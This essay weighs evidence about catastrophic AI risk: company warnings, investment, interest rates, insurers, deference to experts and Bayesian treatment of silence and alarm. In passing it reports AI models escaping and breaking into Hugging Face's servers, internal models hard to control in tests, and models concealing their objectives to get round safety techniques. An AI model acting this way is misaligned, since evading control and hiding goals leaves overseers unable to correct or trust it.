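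Chinese experts may also have had less opportunity to notice the danger. In September, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up to "feel the risks" too. That is an odd safety policy, but his point about evidence is fair. If the most worrying behaviour appears first in the most capable systems, a country some months behind will see it later, so its lack of alarm before then is weaker evidence that the risk is low. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese laboratories think they can piggyback on American work on alignment and security. When laboratories leave the investigation to others, their lack of alarm provides little independent evidence of safety. The same is true of the economists and computer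 scientists in Karnofsky's account, who each assumed that someone else had checked.

A sceptic's acceptance of evidence is informative even when the evidence came from someone else. Sheehan contrasts American safety advocates, who have long been drawn to the conclusion that AI is dangerous, with China's political leaders, who he says judge new evidence without that conclusion in mind. If that is right, an official who becomes worried after reading about the escape of OpenAI's models has shown that the facts can persuade someone outside the concerned group, even though the official has added no new facts about AI. Outsiders can now read what Chinese officials say about the danger, whereas Flyorov had to infer a secret from an absence of articles. They would learn more if Chinese laboratories published the results of their own tests of whether their best models can be kept under control.

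## What companies and investors say and do

The argument from silence is hard to apply to AI companies. Their staff see how the most capable systems behave before anyone else does, but many joined because they already worried about AI, so their alarm doesn't come from outside the concerned group. The technology firms that build the data centres and the investors who buy shares and bonds are closer to outsiders, and the main evidence of their beliefs is how they spend and invest their money.

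### Warnings from inside the AI companies

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns of a real risk that AI progress will speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, though it does not mention deaths. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and a senior executive at Google DeepMind, so the worry is not limited to Anthropic. They asked the American government to help develop ways for companies and countries to slow down together, because each is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

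Jacob Coxon was blunter when he resigned from Anthropic in September. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, not on safety. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

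Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. But according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, he also stressed that the risk from current models was low. His estimate is therefore a forecast about future systems, and working at Anthropic gives him less of an advantage over outsiders in forecasting those than in describing current models.

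*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report from November, draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that the strongest internal models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some wanted to stop training new models altogether. Anonymous sources get no fame from a warning, and a company gains little from a story that it can't safely sell its next product. But nobody knows how many employees disagree, and a model can be unsafe to release because of harms far short of mass death, such as helping thieves break into banks.

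Anthropic gave its own warning in October, in the prospectus it had to publish before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its statement that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors can sue a company that leaves out a danger, so lawyers tend to list remote ones, and Anthropic devoted about 94 of roughly 300 pages to risks. The general warning is weak evidence for that reason. Anthropic’s more specific admission is better evidence. It told investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company had played down the danger to sound normal.

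### Three trillion dollars

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had together committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. Most of it is for data centres, equipment and energy, though the total also includes some unrelated items and leases of up to thirty years. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. Investors put a record $81.3 billion into Anthropic's share sale less than a month after reading that its products might end humanity, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

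People might spend this much even if they expected AI to cause a catastrophe, at least if that catastrophe was human extinction. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, and can either buy AI shares that return 30% if it doesn't or leave the money in a bank at 3%. A dollar in shares is worth 0.9 × 1.30, or $1.17 on average, and a dollar in the bank is worth 0.9 × 1.03, or about $0.93. Extinction wipes out both, so the shares remain the better choice however likely extinction is. The investor would have a reason to stay out only if doing so made extinction less likely, and one investor's refusal is very unlikely to do that. The same reasoning applies to signing a thirty-year lease, because no rent would be paid after extinction.

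The spending is more informative about disasters that people survive. If a terrorist used an AI model to start a pandemic that killed 100 million people, the survivors would sue and governments might close the industry, but money in the bank would keep at least some of its value. If such a disaster made the shares worthless but not the bank deposit, an investor would prefer the bank once the chance of the disaster exceeded about 21%, because 0.79 × 1.30 is about 1.03. So heavy investment is some evidence that investors don't think a ruinous but survivable AI disaster is very likely, but it doesn't show whether they put the chance at 1% or 10%.

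### Building what one calls dangerous

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Because his company is one of the leaders in building AI, doubters may suspect that he does not believe his own figure.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing AI down because it had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's servers that summer. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race at the time, so a general slowdown would have suited it. But Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, whose companies were not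 in the lead, responded favourably. Their approval is only slight evidence that the proposal was more than a competitive manoeuvre, because praising the essay did not commit them to slowing down.

Someone can also sincerely fear a technology and build it because others would build it anyway. Amodei believes that Anthropic makes AI less dangerous because its safety methods spread to competitors. Suppose he thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% with Anthropic and 22% without it. He would then have a good reason to keep building, and he would have the same reason if the figures were 1% and 3%. His decision depends on the difference between the two numbers, so an outsider can't infer from it how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

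Every AI company can adopt this convenient reasoning, and they may all be wrong if their competition adds more danger than their caution removes. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Nobody can observe the world in which Anthropic was never founded, so if he has misjudged the company's effect, he may never have to correct his estimate. A doubter can accept that he is honest and still suspect that he accepted the argument too easily because it lets him run the company.

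Amodei may also think that the danger is small if developers are careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He says that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His estimate of 10% to 25% could then be for a world in which some developers are careless, while his estimate for carefully built AI could be much lower. This reading fits his conduct fairly well, but is harder to square with Hubinger's statement that the company has no plan yet for the hardest part.

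Sacrifices would help distinguish these explanations, and so far Anthropic has made modest ones. It has given outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and a spokesperson told Mills that it delayed training a recent model to improve security. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone, and that its business will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. In September Amodei had written that companies should pursue that process "very carefully, if at all". A cynic would behave this way, but so would someone who was frightened of AI and sure that rivals would go ahead regardless.

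People who think it is wrong to build dangerous AI tend not to join these companies, or they leave, as Coxon did. Most of those who remain have found some reason to stay, whatever they think the risk is, so their continued work is poor evidence that they consider it safe.

### What fear of extinction should do to interest rates

Share prices are little help in judging the risk of extinction because shares pay off only if people survive. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an online post, and then in the draft paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), that interest rates should be more useful. People have little reason to save if they expect to die soon or to be far richer soon. If many people save less, there is less money to lend and borrowers must pay more for it. The real interest rate (the rate after inflation) should therefore rise if investors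 expect AI either to kill everyone or to make everyone rich.

The standard formula is

real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of death + σ × growth

Impatience is how much people prefer to have things now rather than later. Growth is the yearly rise in what people consume, and σ measures how strongly they want to keep their consumption steady. Chow and colleagues use 1% for impatience and 1 for σ. With growth of 2% and no extra risk of death, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone knew that AI would raise growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%.

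Suppose investors see a 10% chance of extinction over the next ten years, spread evenly. A 90% chance of surviving the decade means about a 98.95% chance of surviving each year. The yearly risk of extinction is then about 1.05%, which raises the real interest rate by about one percentage point.

| Chance of extinction within ten years | Yearly risk | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3.0% |
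| 1% | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 1.05% | 4.1% |
| 25% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 9.7% |

Studies of individuals support the claim that people save less and invest less in education when they expect to die sooner. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But Chow and colleagues found essentially no direct evidence on how interest rates respond to a risk of human extinction.

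At the end of 2022, the real rate on both ten-year and thirty-year American government bonds was 1.6%. From these rates, Chow and colleagues concluded that investors expected neither explosive growth nor a high risk of extinction for at least thirty to fifty years. They added that investors might be wrong.

### Where rates stand now

The ten-year real rate had climbed to 2.91% by 2 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026) and was 2.95% a few days later (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). It has risen about 1.3 percentage points since 2022, slightly more than a 10% chance of extinction within ten years would add. This increase does not show that investors now agree with Hubinger.

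Interest rates rise for many reasons. Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) shows that most of the increase in ten-year yields between February and September 2026 was in real rates. The housing economist Tom Lawler compared three models and found that much of the year's increase came from expectations about future short-term rates (reported in EconoTimes, *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise*, 2026). Investors worried that rising inflation would lead the Federal Reserve to raise those rates, according to CBS News' *Why the bond market is freaking out*.

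AI can also raise interest rates without frightening anyone. Companies that borrow hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres compete with other borrowers for the same savings, which can push rates up. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete for wealth before AI takes over their work, because the wealthy will control more of the AI. In the model, this competition alone raises interest rates substantially.

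The formula is too crude for a rate of 2.91% to show that investors see no risk, even though that is almost exactly what it predicts with no risk of death. In March 2022 the ten-year real rate was below −1%, about four points under the formula's prediction for a world without danger, whereas a 10% chance of extinction would change the prediction by only one point. Suppose the formula is typically wrong by two points in either direction, with errors that follow a bell curve. A rate of 2.91% is then about 0.85 times as likely if investors see a 10% chance of extinction within ten years as if they see none, which barely counts against a 10% chance. It is only about 0.003 times as likely if they see a 50% chance. Interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't expect imminent doom, but they provide almost no evidence about whether investors see a risk like the one Hubinger describes.

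Interest rates are even less informative about disasters that leave survivors. Chow and colleagues note that economists expect such disasters to lower real rates, because people save more to get through hard times. If investors expected AI to kill a tenth of humanity and wreck the economy, low rates would be unsurprising. The interest-rate argument therefore applies to extinction, but not to the broader claim that AI will kill large numbers of people.

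### Who would move the rate

Even if some investors are sure the danger is real, their belief may never affect market prices. An investor can bet on higher interest rates by borrowing long-term bonds and selling them, since bonds lose value when rates rise. The bet pays only if other investors become frightened early enough for the investor to spend the winnings. If they stay calm until the catastrophe, the investor loses money every year and dies without profiting.

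Borrowing to spend now, the other way to act on the belief, is a poor plan for someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, because they would have a 90% chance of having to repay the debt. Even someone who thought doom was likely might sensibly plan for survival, since savings matter only if they live to use them. The studies from Malawi and of Huntington's disease suggest that people don't fully reason this way, but those patients expected their families and debts to outlast them.

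Worried investors are also too few to move prices much. Chow and colleagues say that asset prices roughly reflect the average view of investors, weighted by wealth. If people who held 1% of all wealth believed in a 10% risk and everyone else believed in none, the real interest rate would rise by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Most of the other 99% belongs to people and pension funds that have probably never studied the question, so their calm is weak evidence for the same reason as the calm of an expert who hasn't studied it.

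### Bond yields when new models appear

Changes in yields around AI news avoid some of these problems, because most other influences on interest rates should not coincide with that news. Andrews and Farboodi (*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, 2026) studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds followed the same pattern, so real rates fell too.

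Andrews and Farboodi tested whether the average fall across all 30 dates could be luck by randomly moving the dates within each year and recalculating it 5,000 times. After they corrected for having tested many bonds, chance would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time for a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release. For a window of 30 days, it would do so about 13% of the time, which is too often to rule out luck. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases at which forecasters on the website Metaculus came to expect general AI sooner.

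If a new model had made investors more afraid of extinction or more hopeful of explosive growth, yields should have risen, but they fell. In a simple version of the paper's theory, this means that the average release lowered either expected growth or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad. In the second case, the drop was about 0.1 percentage points per release. At that rate, 30 releases would have lowered the yearly chance by nearly three percentage points, which is hard to believe because it is more than the whole real interest rate at the end of 2022.

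Andrews and Farboodi do not insist that investors have lowered their hopes for growth, and they list other explanations. One is that AI may shift income towards rich people who save a lot, which would increase the demand for safe bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* offers another alternative, and Andrews and Farboodi describe a theory of this kind in which AI improves the government's finances and makes its debt safer. The bond manager PIMCO, in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, also thinks that precautionary saving and better public finances could bring rates down. Andrews and Farboodi also report a finding from a follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), that yields fall when companies release models they keep under their own control but rise when they release models that anyone can download.

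The results suggest that bond investors pay attention to AI, so a doubter can reasonably argue that their calm doesn't come from ignorance of the technology. But an investor can follow every new model without ever asking whether a later one might kill people.

### Insurers and the largest losses

Insurers seem better placed than bond investors to notice catastrophic AI risk, because they estimate the chance of rare disasters for a living and lose money when their estimates are too low. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. The requests concerned ordinary liability, such as when a company's chatbot gives a customer false information, and an insurer can refuse to cover such mistakes without any view on whether AI will cause mass death.

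Extinction can't be insured against, since nobody would be left to claim or to pay. A disaster that killed millions would matter a great deal to life insurers, but only up to the point where it bankrupted them. An insurer that can pay $20 billion goes bankrupt whether it owes $50 billion or $5 trillion, so it has little financial reason to study the difference. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, though this is the judgement of a company that needs insurance rather than of an insurer.

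An insurer's refusal to cover a disaster is weak evidence about how likely the disaster is. In the 1950s American insurers would cover a nuclear reactor accident only up to $60 million, and in 1957 Congress passed a law under which the government would pay up to $500 million more. The insurers limited their cover because they had no record of past accidents from which to set a price and a single bad one could have ruined them, not because they thought reactors were likely to explode. An insurer that excluded AI catastrophe might be in the same position. If a life insurer began to charge customers extra for the risk that AI would kill them, that would be stronger evidence, because the insurer would need to estimate the probability to set the price.

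## Weighing other people's reactions against the arguments

Someone who wants to know whether AI might kill large numbers of people can study the arguments about AI or look at how researchers, governments and investors react. Most people do both, and have to decide how to weigh them when they conflict. Some writers recommend deference, which means moving towards a belief because other people hold it, without assessing their reasons. Others think that people who can follow an argument should mostly trust their own judgement of it.

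### The case for deference

In *Common sense as a prior*, Nick Beckstead (2013) recommends believing what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. He suggests the top tenth of people with an Ivy League education or its equivalent as a rough stand-in for that coalition. He wants to judge trustworthiness by signs that many people would accept, such as success in a competitive field, because the people who impress us personally tend to share our blind spots.

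The coalition's opinion is a starting point, and someone with unusual evidence may depart from it. They can check whether the departure is reasonable by trying to persuade members of the coalition, which Beckstead distinguishes from winning an argument. The world's smartest creationist would easily beat an ordinary high-school student in a debate about evolution, but the student should hardly change their mind, because they know somebody else could beat them just as easily arguing the other side.

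Beckstead was writing partly for LessWrong and the effective altruism movement, where many of the people worried about AI come from. He thought outsiders would take these communities more seriously if they knew more about them, but not seriously enough to justify high confidence in the communities' stranger views. Something close to his test has since happened. The case for AI risk has persuaded Hinton, Bengio and a large minority of AI researchers, but months of argument barely changed the superforecasters' minds. By Beckstead's standard, a reader may treat an AI catastrophe as a real possibility but should not be nearly certain of it.

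A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Common sense as a prior* accepted common sense as a starting point but complained that much of the essay treats it as a conclusion that evidence cannot overturn. This is a real problem if the coalition whose judgment Beckstead relies on won't listen to arguments. Beckstead admits that his approach is weakest when people are unwilling to think carefully. He also expects people to try harder to be accurate when a mistake would soon hurt them, and in 2013 hardly anyone expected to be hurt soon by being wrong about AI.

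*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) goes much further. It argues that your own conviction should count for no more than that of any other equally competent person. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. After a long discussion, Adam thinks there is an 80% chance that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice thinks there is a 40% chance. A stranger who knew only this would say 60%, and would do better over 10,000 such trees than someone who always sided with Adam. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too. Adam's 80% already takes into account what he saw when he looked at the leaves, so he would count that evidence twice if he gave his own figure extra weight because the stranger has not seen them.

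Lewis thinks a layperson who disagrees with an expert should move nearly all the way to the expert's view. People often avoid doing so by explaining why the experts are wrong, and Lewis asks them, "How are you better?" Fear of embarrassment and a history of failed forecasts may have made AI researchers poor judges of catastrophe. If so, that makes their calm less informative, but it doesn't make a reader's hunch more reliable, since the reader has biases too and knows less about AI. Lewis's question applies equally to a newspaper reader who dismisses the concerned group as a bubble, since knowing that its members hire their friends doesn't make the reader a better forecaster than they are.

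Anyone who defers still has to choose whom to defer to. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful were coming. Explosives experts would generally have said no, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. With AI, the median estimate of the risk is 0.38% among superforecasters, 5% among AI researchers and 25% among the safety leaders who met in 2026, although the questions differed. Their simple average is about 10%, but some forecasters would instead multiply the three odds and take the cube root, which gives about 4%. A reader has to judge which group knows most about the question and how far its members copied one another. Lewis concedes that making these judgments starts to look like thinking about the question oneself.

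Deference also distorts the evidence for everyone else. Suppose Beatrice moves to 60% after hearing Adam's view. Charlie, whose own estimate is 40%, averages it with Adam's 80% and Beatrice's new 60%, and gets 60%. If Beatrice had given her original estimate of 40%, the average would have been 53%. Charlie has in effect counted Adam's view one and a half times. Lewis suggests keeping two estimates, one for how the evidence looks to you and one that allows for other people's opinions, and usually reporting the first. The surveys of AI researchers did not ask for the two separately, so some answers may partly reflect what respondents thought their colleagues believed.

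### When the reasons replace the people who hold them

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) defends the opposite approach in *Argument Screens Off Authority*. He accepts that if a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks, we should believe the geologist more readily. But he argues that if both then present full technical cases that are equally good, with references that check out, the geologist's reputation adds very little for a listener who can follow all of it.

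In probability theory, one fact screens off another if knowing the first makes the second irrelevant to the question. Yudkowsky's example is a sidewalk next to a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. When the sprinkler is running, the sidewalk has a 90% chance of being slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put that chance at 9%. Once they see the sprinkler running, they should put it at 90% whether or not it is night, because night matters only by making the sprinkler more likely to be on.

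Arguments can screen off authority in the same way. If a claim is true, there tends to be evidence for it, and experts who see that evidence tend to believe the claim. Their belief is therefore a sign that such evidence exists. A person who already has all the evidence learns nothing more from the experts' belief:

P(claim is true | arguments, expert belief) = P(claim is true | arguments)

By this reasoning, both the argument from silence and every warning from a famous scientist would be worthless to anyone who fully understood the case for AI risk, but almost nobody does. Suppose the window overlooking the sprinkler is fogged, so that a running sprinkler looks as if it is running 80% of the time, and one that is off looks that way 20% of the time. You look out at night and it seems to be running. The chance that it is running is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%, so the chance that the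 sidewalk is slippery is about 28%. If the sprinkler never runs by day and you had the same blurred view at noon, the chance would be zero. The time of day, which was irrelevant when you could see clearly, now matters a great deal. In the same way, a reader who only partly follows an argument can still learn a lot from who believes it.

Yudkowsky accepts limits of this kind. A good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and judging a step in the argument may take thirty years of experience. In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson objected that experts rarely give full technical cases to people who can follow them, and that the arguments they present are often only a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought people usually rely too much on authority when they could assess at least some of the argument. He made an exception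 for global warming, where so many observations matter that trying to check them all would work even worse than trying to pick a trustworthy authority.

Some parts of the case for AI catastrophe are easier to check than climate science, and others are harder. Most readers can judge for themselves whether companies that fear their rivals have a reason to keep building, but they have to rely on experts to judge whether training that makes today's models behave well will still work on much more capable ones. Experts do not know this either, so their opinions on that step carry less weight than a climate scientist's opinion about the climate.

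Yudkowsky later gave a more practical defence of personal judgement in *Living in an inadequate world* (2017), a chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He argues that picking the right side in an existing dispute between experts takes far less work than advancing the field yourself, just as guessing which of four runners will win a fifty-kilometre race is easier than winning it. For example, he sided with the economist Scott Sumner against the Bank of Japan after following the arguments and noticing whose short-term predictions came true, without working out a better policy himself.

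The chapter also contains two medical stories. When Yudkowsky's girlfriend began seeing lopsided blobs of colour, he feared a stroke, but nobody in the emergency room seemed very concerned. She was having her first migraine, and he expects every nurse they spoke to knew it. A dermatologist once failed to cure his dandruff, and he found a remedy online eight years later. He concluded that doctors vary so much in competence that he should check their advice and also distrust himself.

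When emergency room nurses are calm about a patient's headache, that is good evidence that it is a migraine and not a stroke, because they have seen many cases of both and would hurry if it looked like a stroke. Nobody has comparable experience with AI more capable than people, so an AI researcher's calm is closer to that of a nurse looking at a disease no hospital has ever treated.

Yudkowsky admits that many people who look for experts outside the mainstream end up trusting faith healers, and that anyone who looks carelessly for broken institutions will find them everywhere. Lewis, who is more pessimistic, thinks even the most admired contrarians are wrong most of the time, though they are right more often than chance would predict. He compares them to venture capitalists, whose few successes pay for many failures. If he is right, a contrarian's warning is a good reason to investigate a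 danger but not to be sure it is real.

### What a layperson can check

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how someone who can't assess the evidence directly could have good reason to trust one expert over another. He considers the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, and their credentials, interests and past records.

Laypeople cannot tell whether some expert claims are true, but they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first has greater expertise. Readers can apply this test to the exchange between Pinker and Alexander, where Alexander hardly answers Pinker's point about slow experiments. Goldman warns that quick, polished answers can be a sign of coaching, so written exchanges are a better test than live debates.

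Credentials are little help in choosing between the experts here, because Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a prize and disagree. Financial interests help only when one side has much more at stake than the other. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. AI companies have an obvious interest in selling their products, but AI safety organisations also have an interest in the danger being taken seriously, because donors pay them to study it. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole field, which outsiders can hardly detect because every expert they could consult has it.

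Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a layperson can get. A layperson can't check the statement "There will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130" today, but anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it on that day by looking up. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that most people don't. By this standard, the people who expected rapid AI progress have done well. For example, the AI specialists in the 2022 tournament gave AI's success at the mathematical olympiad 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. A reader who had considered the two groups equally good judges of AI progress should now favour the specialists by odds of 3.7 to 1, although a single question is a weak basis for comparing them.

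The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, is a sceptic who accepts this record. He examines a set of three predictions that he says many people working on AI safety share:

1. Within a few years, AI will do most of the work of building better AI, which will greatly speed up progress.
2. This will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task.
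3. These systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive.

Williams doubts the speed and scale of all three. Extremely strange things rarely happen, so he thinks a forecast of the fastest transformation in history needs extraordinary evidence. But he calls his position "responsible AI scepticism" because it accepts how fast AI is improving. He notes that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. Since 2024, the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete half the time has doubled every three to four months, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, probably in large part because of AI itself. Williams also points out that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, had just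 proved the Riemann hypothesis.

Williams treats other people's opinions much as this evidence suggests he should. He doesn't dismiss the predictions as a fraud, because AI pioneers and successful forecasters support them, but he gives more weight to the arguments and trends behind the predictions. He knows of no decisive argument against them, and he thinks even the best objections don't overturn their general direction. He concludes that sceptics have to accept that the concerned group might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in public decisions.

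However, none of the three predictions is about people dying. A person could accept all of them and still expect the new systems to cure diseases under human supervision. Goldman's test works poorly for predictions of catastrophe itself, because by the time a layperson could check one by looking around, it would be too late to use the answer.

### How far silence and alarm should move a belief

Suppose a reader starts with a 10% estimate that AI will kill large numbers of people, or odds of 1:9. They think outside institutions would stay silent 30% of the time if the danger were real and 90% of the time if it were not. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.3 / 0.9, or 1/3, which lowers the odds to 1:27, a probability of about 3.6%.

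Another reader also starts at 10% but thinks outsiders would probably overlook a real danger or keep quiet about it, and so would be silent 80% of the time even if the danger were real. The ratio is then 0.8 / 0.9, and silence lowers this reader's estimate only to 9%.

The same numbers determine what each reader must conclude if outsiders are alarmed. If outsiders are silent 30% of the time when there is danger and 90% of the time when there is none, they are alarmed 70% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second.

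| Chance of silence if the danger is real | Chance of silence if it is not | Estimate after silence | Estimate after alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 3.6% | 44% |
| 80% | 90% | 9% | 18% |

The reader who found silence more reassuring has to find alarm more worrying, because the possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is, must average out to the original 10%. The first reader gives silence an 84% chance and alarm a 16% chance. Silence would lower this reader's estimate to 3.6% and alarm would raise it to 44%, for a weighted average of about 10%. If alarm would not have changed the estimate, silence could not have changed it either.

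Outsiders' silence can count heavily while their alarm counts for little, but only if they are very easily frightened. Suppose they would raise the alarm 95% of the time if the danger were real and 50% of the time if it were not. Silence would then lower the estimated probability of danger from 10% to 1.1%, while alarm would raise it only to 17%. A doubter who dismisses the warnings of 2026 by saying that governments panic about everything is assuming that governments are this easily frightened. But such governments would probably not have stayed calm about AI for years, so it is hard to dismiss their alarm this way while also explaining their earlier calm as the normal response to a safe technology.

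The alarm of 2026 should still move people less than the table suggests, because many of the leaders who spoke up may have been echoing the same American headlines. Suppose leaders who would otherwise have stayed calm had a 50% chance of repeating those headlines, whether or not the danger was real. The first reader should then expect alarm 85% of the time with a real danger (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) and 55% of the time without one (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), so the ratio falls from 7 to about 1.5.

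| Chance that a calm leader repeats the headlines | First reader's estimate after alarm | Second reader's estimate after alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44% | 18% |
| 10% | 30% | 14% |
| 50% | 15% | 11% |

The bottom row seems closest for speeches made in November 2026. The loss-of-control scenario in China's 2024 safety framework deserves a smaller discount because it appeared two years before those headlines. But Western research had already influenced Chinese experts by 2024.

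Even in the bottom row, the first reader's estimate should roughly quadruple. This reader had lowered it to 3.6% because outsiders were silent, and should raise it to about 15% after accepting that they no longer are. Most of the increase comes from undoing the earlier reduction for silence.

The first reader might object that the years of calm before 2026 should count separately. Counting that calm at its full ratio of 1/3, along with the discounted alarm, gives an estimate of about 5%. But the calm deserves its full weight only if a real danger would already have alarmed people by then. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the systems of late 2025 were not capable of escaping human control, so a well-informed observer could have been calm then even if a danger was coming. The weaker one thinks the early signs would have been, the closer the estimate should be to 15%.

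### Ten observers or one

Goldman used Bayes' rule to work out when a second opinion adds anything to the first. Let X and Y stand for two people's belief in a hypothesis H. Together they have the likelihood ratio

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not-H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not-H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not-H)]

The first term on the right is the value of X's opinion alone. The second is what Y adds, given that X already believes H. If X is a guru and Y is a devoted follower, Y will agree whether H is true or false, so both probabilities in the second term are 1, their ratio is 1, and Y's agreement adds nothing. The ratio is also 1 if Y agrees with X 80% of the time, whether H is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

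A second opinion adds evidence if the person giving it would sometimes have caught the first person's mistake. They might have run a separate experiment, or looked for flaws in the first person's reasoning and found none. So a Chinese official who read about OpenAI's escaped models and had engineers check the details would add to the evidence, but one who only repeated an American headline would not.

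Suppose ten observers are silent about AI risk, and each would be silent 45% of the time if the danger were real and 90% of the time if it were not. One observer's silence then has a likelihood ratio of 1/2. The combined weight of all ten silences can vary enormously, depending on how the other nine observers made up their minds after the first.

| How the other nine decide | Combined likelihood ratio | A 10% estimate falls to |
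|---|---|---|
| Each judges separately | 1/1,024 | 0.01% |
| Each has an 80% chance of copying the first, and otherwise judges separately | about 1/5 | 2.3% |
| Each always copies the first | 1/2 | 5.3% |

Ten observers who copy others four times out of five provide only slightly more evidence than two independent ones. A doubter's list of ten calm institutions may therefore be anything from overwhelming evidence to almost none, and we can't tell which from its length.

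In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that its formal proof makes an illegitimate assumption. The principle may not hold when followers chose their leader carefully. If thousands of people follow a forecaster because each has checked the forecaster's record, their loyalty is evidence that the record is good. But a reader who has already looked at the record learns little from the followers, and their number provides no new facts about AI.

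The close agreement among language models in a November 2026 study is easy to mistake for evidence. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers a question Katja Grace had put to AI researchers in 2023, about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question.

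Averaging the models' answers may not cancel out their errors, because language models learn from much of the same text and can all make the same mistake. Lewis explains the usual formula, in which the expected error of an average is the standard deviation of the individual estimates divided by the square root of their number. The formula works for people guessing the number of sweets in a jar because they make different mistakes. The models' 241 answers had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, so applying the formula would give a risk of 10%, give or take about 0.3 percentage points, which is absurdly precise for a question on which experts differ so widely.

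Kauk does not regard the answers as independent judgements and suggests that they probably echo training data that includes published surveys of experts. Eighteen percent of the explanations referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Newer models' answers were more alike than older models' answers but no higher, as one would expect if developers were using increasingly similar data and methods.

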